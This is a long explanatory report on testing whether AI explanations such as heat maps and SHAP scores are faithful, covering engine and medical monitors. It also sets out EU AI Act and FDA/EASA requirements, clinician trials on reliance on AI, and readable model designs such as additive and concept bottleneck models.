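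Medical networks have the same problem. Arun and colleagues compared maps from two copies of a network that detects collapsed lungs. The average similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 depending on the method, whereas two networks trained to outline the collapsed area scored 0.98. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports on chest X-ray networks trained five times, with only the random starting weights changed. Both their accuracy and the overlap between their maps and experts' markings varied substantially.

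### Planting a shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built networks with a known defect. In one experiment, a network estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, and the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto the training images from the youngest group. To confirm that the network had learned this shortcut, they required that adding the tag to other children's X-rays change the prediction to the youngest group more than 85% of the time. For a network trained without the tags, the limit was 10%.

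When the test images contained the tag, the maps from four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 out of 1 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. But the clean network's maps also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a network relies on it. All four methods performed poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a visible mark.

The defect is hardest to detect when an engineer does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective in this case, and the people in their 200-person trial did no better. However, for three of the four methods, the maps from the defective and clean networks did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers' scale counts as weak. This difference would be of little help to an engineer with only one network,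 since no untagged image can show a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all.

These experiments used images, and Adebayo and colleagues leave open whether the results carry over to sensor data. An engine operator could test this by slightly raising one pressure reading in every training recording from the last 30 cycles before failure, then training a second network on the altered data. Adding the same offset to a healthy engine's pressure readings should shorten the life the second network predicts, which would confirm that it has learned the shortcut. The operator would then apply the explanation method to both networks' predictions on the same altered recordings. The pressure sensor should rank high only for the second network. A subtler planted signal, such as a changed relationship between two sensors, would be closer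 to the blurred background in the image experiments.

Developers can also look for shortcuts without an explanation. *RoentMod* adds a synthetic disease to a real chest X-ray and measures how a classifier's predictions for other diseases change. If adding one disease raises the score for an unrelated one, the classifier has probably learned that they occur together.

### Building data with a known answer

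*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes a task where the correct explanation is known in advance. Each image contains more than one object, but only one determines the label. A network that predicts the label accurately must be using that object, so a good saliency map should highlight it and not the others.

For an engine network, a tester could join recordings from two unrelated engines into one input and train the network to predict the first engine's remaining life. The explanation should then give the second recording scores close to zero. The two recordings must not share any influence, such as the weather, or the network could use the second as a suppressor, subtracting the shared influence from the first. If the prediction stayed the same when the tester swapped in a different second recording, that would confirm that the prediction does not depend on it.

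The ordinary C-MAPSS data do not provide a known answer to check an explanation against, because the simulator's designers know which component is failing but not which readings a particular network uses. In the three test engines closest to failure, Integrated Gradients gave the most credit to exhaust temperature, static pressure and other readings related to the failing compressor. Nguyen and colleagues rightly call this an illustration rather than evidence.

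Testing a prediction based on the explanation provides better evidence. Jutte and Odyurt's SHAP scores suggested that their network relied mostly on the level of the current, and many of its errors occurred where the levels of normal and fanless operation overlapped. They reasoned that a longer recording would resolve the ambiguity by showing more than one level. Lengthening the window from 100 to 400 points raised accuracy from 83.8% to 92.3%. The explanation led to a useful change, but a longer window might have helped even if the network relied on something else.

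### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Researchers often test medical heat maps by checking whether they match the areas that radiologists mark. As a control, Arun and colleagues used the average of all the markings in their training and validation images. This average mask was the same for every patient and involved no network, yet it located pneumonia better than seven of the eight heat-map methods. All eight did worse than a network trained to locate pneumonia. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate the disease when users mainly want to know where it is.

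*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but the brightest point on its map fell inside the marked area 29% less often than the point a radiologist chose. The map could be inaccurate even when the network classified accurately. For example, the network was excellent at detecting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but Grad-CAM's brightest point landed on the device only 36% of the time.

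*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested saliency maps on 520 findings from a hospital whose images the networks had not trained on. Grad-CAM's brightest point was inside the marked area for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

It is less clear what such results mean for faithfulness. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a poor match could come from either the heat map or the classifier. If a classifier detects a chest drain instead of a collapsed lung, a faithful map should not highlight the lung. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) cites a brain-scan dataset in which earlier researchers could predict tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. A map that concentrated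 on the tumour might look better but hide what the network used. Conversely, the scorecards in *AtomEx* (2026) reproduced a chest X-ray classifier's decisions with a balanced accuracy of about 94%, but the regions they relied on had an overlap of only about 0.24 to 0.27 with the radiologists' markings.

Newer studies therefore also change the image and check whether the prediction changes. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compares each map with control boxes placed elsewhere in the image and with radiologists' outlines, then covers 256 patches one at a time to see which ones affect the prediction. Every vision-language model it examined failed at least one of these three tests, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. Even when a classifier passes, its maps may correlate only weakly with the measured effects of covering each patch. *Rethinking weakly supervised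 localization on chest radiographs* (2026) cites two classifiers that served as successful controls in earlier work, with correlations of only 0.21 and 0.17.

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) edits the area that experts marked and keeps only the cases in which the edit shows that this area drives the model's prediction. In those cases, a map that misses the area is wrong about the model. But the test leaves out the cases in which the model relies on something else, where a doctor would most need a warning.

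### What to file with an explanation

Nguyen and colleagues want three items beside any heat map that accompanies a work order: the network's accuracy on the standard test engines, the deletion curve and the agreement between training runs. The failures above call for a somewhat longer record:

- **Network and accuracy:** the version of the network and its error on engines it did not train on.
- **Question and settings:** what the scores measure, and the baseline, replacement values and random seed behind them. Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers most of these.
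- **Randomised weights:** the correlation between signed scores and the overlap among the top readings, next to the same figures for two different engines.
- **Deletion and insertion:** both curves, with random deletions on the same axes and at least two kinds of replacement value.
- **Noise:** the level, the reason for choosing it, and the change in both the ranking and the prediction.
- **Retraining:** the number of training runs and how well their top readings agree, with a randomised network for comparison.
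- **Known answers:** each shortcut or artificial dataset tried, how often the explanation was right, and how often it raised a false alarm on a clean network.
- **Gaps:** every test that the explanation failed and every test that nobody ran.

The operator has to do most of this work once for each version of the network, not for each alarm. Retraining produces new weights, so the operator has to repeat the tests before using the old record with the new network.

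## What regulators require and what operators do with explanations

The tests so far compare an explanation with the network, but regulators are mostly concerned with whether the people who rely on a system know enough to use it safely.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer, so an airline that buys an engine monitor is a deployer.

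Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The instructions must also, but only "where applicable", describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and include information that helps deployers interpret that output. These two requirements come closest to requiring an explanation, but a provider could argue that a system with no explanation function has nothing to report under the first.

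Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a weaker requirement than showing that users resist the bias.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A deployer could do this without describing how the network computed its output.

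None of the three articles mentions weights or requires anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful. The closest wording is in Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation that providers prepare for the authorities. The list includes the system's general logic and "the relevance of the different parameters", but does not specify whether "parameters" means trained weights. Recital 72 states that deployers should be able to understand how the system works, but recitals only guide the interpretation of the binding articles.

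A regulator could still read the existing text as requiring faithful explanations. Article 13 requires the information in the instructions to be correct, and a heat map that stays the same when the weights are randomised could mislead anyone told that it shows why the network made its prediction. But the Act doesn't specify a test or a pass mark.

Technical standards may eventually supply both. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on transparency and human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. The draft prEN 18229-3 covers these two subjects, and in March 2026 Serbia's standards institute opened a project to adopt it (ISS, *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026*, 2026). A separate technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), includes methods for evaluating explainability, but it is voluntary.

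### When the duties begin and which monitors they cover

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because standards and national authorities were not ready. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86, but it delays Articles 13 and 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

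Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, and the Omnibus did not change that date. However, the right it grants concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

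The type of product matters as much as the date:

| What the AI monitors | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and their engines | Only through aviation rules | No |
| Industrial machinery | Only through machinery rules, due by 2 August 2028 | No |
| Patients, as a medical device | Directly, from 2 August 2028 | Only for a use listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage |
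| Water, gas or electricity supply | Directly, from 2 December 2027 | No |

The table assumes that the system is high-risk, which often depends on whether it is a "safety component". Under the Omnibus, software used solely to optimise performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A model that only helps an airline save fuel would probably not qualify, but one that helps decide whether an engine may keep flying probably would.

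*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future aviation rules. For medical devices, the Commission may limit some of the Act's duties where device law already gives equal protection. Article 86 excludes safety components in road traffic and critical digital infrastructure as well as utilities, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes. The Act's only individual right to an explanation, Article 86, therefore does not cover most of the monitoring in which a wrong output could kill someone.

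### Aviation and medical guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the aviation rules in two proposals, neither of which is binding yet. The first, NPA 2025-07 from November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. The second will link them to existing aviation law, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

In June 2026 the agency also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, a guidance document. The proposal extends the paper to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, and to operations where no human may be present. The comment period closed on 12 August.

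EASA (2026) summarised its approach for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, writing that "the level of explanation should be fit for the safety and operational context". It suggested questions for regulators to ask applicants, such as how they selected their data, how they verified the model's performance and whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. One question is about how applicants address explanations, but none is about weights or faithfulness. The agency came closer in its first guidance, from 2021, where it asked applicants to ensure that an explanation is valid but let them choose how.

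The summary also says that a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A mechanic who inspects only the engines that a monitor flags does not fully verify its outputs, because the engines it passes as healthy include those with faults it missed.

United States law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. To meet this condition, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2022 guidance recommends a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and its validation results. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or physiological signals, so it excludes most patient monitors.

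For AI that does count as a device, draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers describe the model, its data, its performance and its known limitations, and includes a sample summary sheet for users. As in Europe, the guidance focuses on what users need to know, which manufacturers can provide without interpretable weights.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong outputs?

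An explanation can help by making people more likely to accept a system's right outputs or reject its wrong ones. It can also make them more likely to accept any output, right or wrong. Average accuracy does not distinguish these effects, because people who agree with a system that is usually right will usually be right too.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomised 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to see a model's predictions with or without heat maps. The clinicians judged written cases of acute respiratory failure, deciding whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

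Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that level in percentage points.

| Source of the prediction | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models harmed clinicians' diagnoses far more than the standard model helped them, and the heat maps reduced that harm only a little. The 95% confidence interval for the heat maps' effect ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial is compatible with a moderate benefit or a slight harm. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, which in principle should have warned the clinicians.

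In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found that explanations helped people working with AI. Factory workers made 9,600 judgments about whether electronic products were defective, and radiologists made 5,650 judgments about lung lesions on chest X-rays. Everyone had AI support, but only some saw heat maps explaining the AI's predictions. The heat maps raised performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 in radiology. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend explanations in medicine, stress that these experts became better at both following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones.

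In a third experiment, the type of explanation mattered mainly when the AI was right. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians AI advice on chest X-rays. A local explanation marked the relevant part of the image, while a global one showed similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%.

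On these figures, if the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, local explanations would lead to about 859 correct diagnoses and global ones to about 794. All of that gain would come from cases where the AI is right, which a hospital looking only at the totals would miss. Of the 100 wrong outputs, physicians would correct about 24 with local explanations and 26 with global ones. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either type was better than none.

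Newer medical studies leave the same question open. In an eye-tracking study published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, Chanda and colleagues had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images of moles and melanomas. The dermatologists' accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI system that gave explanations in dermatological terms than with one that gave none. In the group's earlier study of 116 dermatologists, explanations increased confidence and trust but did not significantly improve accuracy.

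In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, Hur and colleagues (2025) measured how far 63 doctors moved towards an AI system's advice about ordering blood before surgery. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average was 0.50 with the advice alone, 0.61 with SHAP scores, and 0.73 with SHAP scores and an explanation in clinical language. Following the advice more closely is an improvement only if the advice is right.

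Most of these results fit the argument in Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people outperform the AI only when they make its answer easier to check. A heat map over a scratched circuit board directs the worker to the scratch, which is visible whether or not the map is faithful, but a heat map over a lung does much less to settle whether the cause is pneumonia or heart failure. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports five experiments with 731 people, mostly on solving mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided.

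Sensor readings are a hard case on this account. If SHAP attributes a loss of 30 cycles to exhaust temperature, a mechanic can confirm that the reading is high but cannot tell from it whether the engine is worn. None of these trials used engine data, so an airline should run its own before assuming its explanations help. The trial should include cases where the network is wrong, and the airline should report results for right and wrong outputs separately.

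### The dispute over explanations in medicine

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that doctors cannot use existing methods to decide whether to trust a prediction about an individual patient. A heat map may show that part of a lung influenced the prediction without showing which feature of that part mattered. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the model used the same features a doctor would. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough validation on varied groups of patients instead, but still saw a use for explanations in helping developers and auditors find faults across many cases.

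A harsher critique, *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021), called such explanations "fool's gold" because they rationalise an output without giving a real understanding of it. Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Hatherley and colleagues, though they take the other side, cite one study in which explanations with no content produced about as much trust as real ones, and another in which explanations sometimes increased automation bias.

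They first cite results like Senoner's, which show that an explanation can improve decisions without reproducing the model's computation. They also cite evidence that explanations help users predict how an output will change when the input changes. A doctor who can do that understands something about how the system behaves. Finally, they extend their comparison with the colleagues doctors already rely on, whose explanations can also be biased and make listeners overconfident.

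The comparison with human experts is weaker than it looks because a doctor can question a colleague and learn over the years when that colleague tends to be wrong, but can't question a heat map. A defect in a model can also affect every hospital that uses it. However, the critics' strongest evidence concerns particular methods and tasks, and it does not rule out an explanation that lets a doctor check the diagnosis directly.

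The two sides disagree less about what a hospital should do. Hatherley and colleagues would add "institutional explanations", which tell doctors who built the system, what the builders did to avoid bias and where the system is known to fail. That is close to the validation evidence that Ghassemi and colleagues want. They still disagree about whether a doctor should also see a heat map beside each prediction. The trials suggest that the hospital should test that particular display, including with wrong predictions, before deciding.

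### Seconds to act, weeks to investigate

A nurse who hears an alarm has to decide almost at once, while an engineer investigating a missed alarm may have weeks. EASA distinguishes these needs in the 2024 issue of its concept paper, which covers explanations during operation under human factors and treats explanations for development and later investigation separately. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA reasons that clinicians facing a time-critical decision are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so the exemption for reviewable software should not cover tools used for such decisions.

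An operator with seconds to act mostly needs to know what the alarm means, how often such alarms are false, whether the sensors are working, and what to do. If there is room for a reason, the operator should be able to check it at a glance, as with a vibration reading that a second sensor confirms. In the eye-tracking study, dermatologists made more eye movements over an image when they disagreed with the AI, a sign of greater mental effort. A detailed attribution map would therefore add to the operator's work when the alarm was already hard to judge. It is better to decide during training when to override the system, and automatic safeguards that need no explanation can provide some of the protection.

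An investigator needs a faithful explanation because the airline may redesign or withdraw the network based on it. To reproduce the prediction, the investigator needs the exact version of the network, the readings it received and the outputs it gave; a picture of the heat map alone is not enough. Article 13 helps by requiring instructions, where relevant, on how to collect, store and interpret a system's logs. With those records, the investigator can remove inputs, compare retrained networks, repeat the tests in the explanation's file and have a mechanic open the engine.

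## Using a model simple enough to be read directly

An investigator could skip many of these steps if the model were short enough to read. Rudin proposes using such models for high-stakes decisions and would allow a black box only where no readable model performs as well. In her example, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as accurately as the COMPAS model.

Readable models range from points-based scorecards to deep networks with an unusual internal formula. Depending on the model, the explanation covers either the whole path from measurement to alarm or only the last step, with an ordinary network doing the rest.

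### Scoring systems and small trees

A scoring system gives whole-number points for simple conditions and compares the total with a threshold. An airline might give an engine 2 points for an exhaust temperature more than 30°C above usual, 2 for strong vibration and 1 for falling oil pressure, and raise the alarm at 3. An engine with a hot exhaust and falling oil pressure scores 3, which raises the alarm. A mechanic can check this by hand and see that neither condition alone would have been enough. A small decision tree is just as easy to follow.

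These rules are the entire calculation, so they explain completely and faithfully how the model gets from its inputs to its prediction. But if another network produces the "strong vibration" input from raw sound, that network still needs explaining.

The thresholds are easy to over-interpret. An engine gets no points at 29.9°C and 2 points at 30.1°C, although nothing in the engine changes at 30°C. *FlagGAM* (2026), which builds a model from such threshold rules, warns that learned thresholds may reflect measurement artefacts and should not be treated as diagnostic without being checked against expert knowledge.

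Finding a good small tree is also harder than reading one. Standard software chooses splits one at a time and does not revise earlier ones. A newer method, Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, searches for a provably optimal tree over yes-or-no features and tends to find smaller trees. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found that methods that enforce this kind of simplicity take significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". The extra training time is needed only once for each version of the model.

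### Additive models

An additive model replaces the points with smooth or stepped curves, one for each input:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a starting value and fⱼ is the curve for input j. For an alarm, g converts the probability p of a fault into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) points out that a person can reproduce a prediction by reading one value off each graph and adding them up. Suppose the curves for three sensors give these values for one engine:

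| Term | Reading | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | −3.0 |
| Exhaust temperature | 40°C above usual | +2.6 |
| Vibration | 6 mm/s | +1.2 |
| Oil pressure | Usual | −0.5 |
| Total | | +0.3 |

A total of 0.3 is a probability of 57%, which triggers an alarm set at 50%. If the vibration curve is at −0.2 for the usual 3 mm/s, then normal vibration would have lowered the total to −1.1 and the probability to 25%, and the alarm would not have sounded. We can infer this because the vibration term doesn't depend on the other sensors' readings. No attribution score for an ordinary network supports that inference so directly.

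Adding 1 to the whole temperature curve and subtracting 1 from the whole vibration curve changes no prediction, so software usually shifts each curve to average zero over the training data. The +1.2 is therefore relative to an average engine, but the drop of 1.4 between 6 and 3 mm/s stays the same however the curves are shifted.

The best-known version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced its software, explains that training improves one curve at a time, in rotation and in very small steps, so the order of the inputs does not matter. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) uses an EBM to predict deaths in intensive care and plots the curve for the P/F ratio, a measure of how well a patient's lungs take up oxygen.

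A model that adds up a separate curve for each input cannot represent an alarm that should sound only when two sensors, each reading high or low, disagree. The two cases in which the sensors agree use the same four curve values as the two in which they disagree, so both pairs of cases have the same combined total. The two disagreeing cases therefore can't both lie above a threshold while both agreeing cases lie below it. An EBM can fix this by adding a few terms that each depend on two inputs, which software draws as heat maps. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that in practice the contours of these maps are too irregular for anyone to check against engineering knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each map to a single smooth bump. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with them.

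Even a perfectly readable curve can mislead a mechanic. Haufe and colleagues argue that additive models still assign importance to suppressor variables, such as the air sensor that corrected the exhaust reading for the weather. An additive model of that engine would contain a falling curve for air temperature, which a mechanic could misread in the same way as the negative weight. Haufe and colleagues point to PatternGAM, which needs the data as well as the curves and extends the activation pattern to additive models by relating each input to the output separately.

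### Concept bottleneck models

Additive models need inputs that mean something individually, which rules out pixels. A concept bottleneck model first uses a deep network to predict named concepts, then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone, usually with a linear formula. An engine model might score compressor wear, fan wear and sensor trouble from 0 to 1, then compute

alarm score = 3 × compressor wear + 2 × fan wear − 2 × sensor trouble

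The second step is as easy to read as a scoring system. A mechanic who opens the engine and finds the compressor in good condition can set the "compressor wear" concept to 0 and see whether the alarm persists. However, the design does not guarantee that the concept labeled "compressor wear" actually measures compressor wear.

The usual problem is leakage, in which a concept score carries extra information about the outcome. Suppose old engines fail sooner. The network could score equally worn compressors 0.97 in an old engine and 0.91 in a young one, and the alarm would then depend partly on age, even though the score is labeled "wear". *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helped it predict "male". Leakage does not lower accuracy, so accuracy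 figures do not reveal it. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), pairs of models with similar accuracy had very different amounts of leakage.

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure leakage for each concept as

CTL = max(0, I(c; y)/H(y) − I(c*; y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome y, and I is how much of that uncertainty is removed by knowing the predicted concept c or the true concept c*. If knowing the compressor's true state removes 40% of the uncertainty and knowing the network's score removes 50%, the leakage is 0.10.

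A low leakage score can be misleading. A concept score that loses 10 points of genuine information through errors and gains 10 through leakage would show zero leakage. A model can also score low by bypassing its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reported leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.108 for the worst design, and only 0.002 for a design called ECBM, which scored low because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

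*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that is easier to interpret, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the image or the outcome, so a model that predicts only from the concepts should do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. Any accuracy above chance is leakage. A popular design that doesn't need people to label concepts leaked strongly, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. An airline could run the same test by shuffling its mechanics' wear reports.

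Rounding each concept to yes or no reduces the hidden information it can carry, though *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some can still get through. Alshami and colleagues found that models with rounded concepts often predicted the outcome less well and were harder to train. They also found that concept scores consistently depended too little on the right part of the image, even in accurate models. An ordinary network converts the readings into concepts, and it needs the same tests as any other network.

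### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an input by how closely it resembles typical examples learned in training. Its explanations take the form "this engine looks like that one, which failed", which suits mechanics and doctors who already reason from past cases.

Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, built one for monitoring tasks such as detecting malware and network intrusions. Their network, XSEC, gives each prototype a mask that selects a few input features. An encoder turns the selected features into a list of numbers, and the similarity to the prototype is

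s = log((D² + 1) / (D² + ε))

where D is the distance between the two lists and ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. A final layer adds up the similarities with fixed weights. XSEC's average accuracy on five tasks was 97.33%, a figure that does not separate missed attacks from false alarms.

The classification depends only on the input's similarities to the prototypes, and a feature that a prototype's mask sets to zero cannot affect the similarity to that prototype. But XSEC's prototypes are lists of numbers inside the encoder, and Shreekumar and colleagues accept that showing them to an analyst would be pointless. They instead show importance scores for the features, which they calculate by adding up the masks of the best-matching prototypes of the predicted class, weighted by similarity. This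 sum leaves out the final layer's weights and every other prototype, so a feature could change the decision by making the input less similar to a rival class without ever appearing in the explanation.

Image networks can display their prototypes as patches of training pictures, but an image may match a prototype because of something people don't see. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) showed that traces of JPEG compression, invisible to most viewers, could change which prototypes an image matched. Similarly, two engine recordings might look alike to a mechanic because both show a hot engine, while the encoder matches them on the noise from a particular model of sensor.

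### Networks with exact contributions

B-cos networks are deep networks whose output splits exactly into contributions from the inputs. Each unit has weights ŵ scaled to length 1 and no added constant, and computes

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

The cosine measures how well the input x lines up with the weights. B is usually larger than 1, so that poorly aligned inputs produce weak responses, which pushes the weights during training to resemble the patterns they detect. For any one input the cosine is a number, so each layer acts as a table of weights. Multiplying the tables together gives one set of weights for that input, and the contributions add up exactly to the output.

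Exact contributions still do not show how the output would change if an input changed. With B = 2, weights of (1, 0) and readings of (4, 3), the cosine is 0.8 and the output is 3.2, all of it credited to the first reading. If the second reading fell to 0, the cosine would rise to 1 and the output to 4, even though the second reading's contribution had been zero.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) adds concepts to this design by putting a sparse autoencoder inside a B-cos network and passing only its reconstruction to the later layers. The prediction therefore has to pass through the autoencoder's features, which in an ordinary network would only describe the computation afterwards. As a result, each class score is an exact sum of concept contributions, and each concept's activation is an exact sum over pixels. When FaCT misclassified a basketball picture as volleyball, the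 contributions showed that concepts for a ball, jerseys and bare limbs had supported both classes.

Removing concepts in order of their contribution lowered the class scores faster than removing them in the order given by older importance measures. A few concepts that were active on every image caused part of the steep drop in early layers, but ordering by contribution still lowered the scores faster when the researchers left those concepts in place.

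Nobody chose FaCT's concepts, so some of them mean nothing to a person. In one study, 38 volunteers rated the concepts as much easier to interpret than a B-cos network's own channels, but gave some of the concepts low scores. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues state that a faithful explanation need not be interpretable. They also leave open whether a network without the unreadable concepts could perform as well.

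### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that choosing a readable model usually does not reduce accuracy when the inputs are structured and meaningful, such as age or exhaust temperature. She reasons partly from the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data equally well, so a simple one is probably among them. *InterpretML* likewise described EBM as comparable in accuracy to the best methods of 2019, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Billa and colleagues cite a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between readability and accuracy. Their own study covers 216 datasets but compares 16 readable methods only with one another. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best at predicting quantities, while no method was consistently best at classification.

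*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a broader public benchmark, assembled by hand from 51 real datasets. It ranks models with Elo ratings, as in chess. A model rated 400 points above another should win on about 91% of datasets. The table uses the October 2026 ratings reprinted in *TabAbax* (2026). All the models except Kumo-Tabular were tuned and combined over several settings.

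| Model | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |
| EBM (additive) | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| NN-Torch (plain neural network) | 1,271 | 1,298 | 1,249 |
| XGBoost (many trees) | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| RealMLP (improved neural network) | 1,476 | 1,464 | 1,670 |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained on other tables) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |

The 2019 claim holds for classification when the comparison is with a plain neural network, which performs about as well as EBM. XGBoost should have a modest edge, beating EBM on about 59% of the classification datasets. For regression (predicting a quantity such as remaining life), it should beat EBM on 84%. The best pretrained model should beat EBM on about 98% of all the datasets. The claim was therefore reasonable for its time, but other models have since improved, and choosing an additive model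 now gives up more predictive performance than it did then.

Elo ratings measure how often a model wins, not by how much. On the regression datasets, EBM's average gap to the best method was 16.4%, compared with 11.1% for XGBoost and 0.7% for Kumo-Tabular. The ratings are also uncertain because there are only 13 such datasets, and EBM's uncertainty range extends up to 190 points below its rating.

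Some readable networks do better than additive models. *XNNTab* (2025), which builds its predictions from sparse features of the inputs, matched XGBoost on two datasets and did slightly worse on three others.

Haufe and colleagues call the supposed trade-off misleading for a different reason. They argue that even simple models are not unambiguously interpretable. This is a fair warning that an operator who switches to a simple model may gain less interpretability than expected, but it doesn't affect how much accuracy the operator loses.

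#### Sensor streams, images and raw signals

TabArena leaves out data in which time matters, so its results do not settle the question for engines. They are more relevant if engineers first turn each recording into a table of meaningful quantities, such as the average exhaust temperature over 30 cycles and its trend. How well a simple model works then depends largely on whether those quantities capture the fault. The 500th sample of a raw vibration signal, like a pixel in an image, has no fixed meaning, because starting the recording a moment later would move every peak. A separate curve for each sample would therefore be useless.

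For images, the models that can be read directly are themselves deep networks. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, FaCT was less than 3% less accurate than the B-cos networks it was built from, and on a dataset of bird species it was less than 1% less accurate. Neither figure includes any accuracy lost by switching from an ordinary network to B-cos. FaCT added less than 0.2 milliseconds per image.

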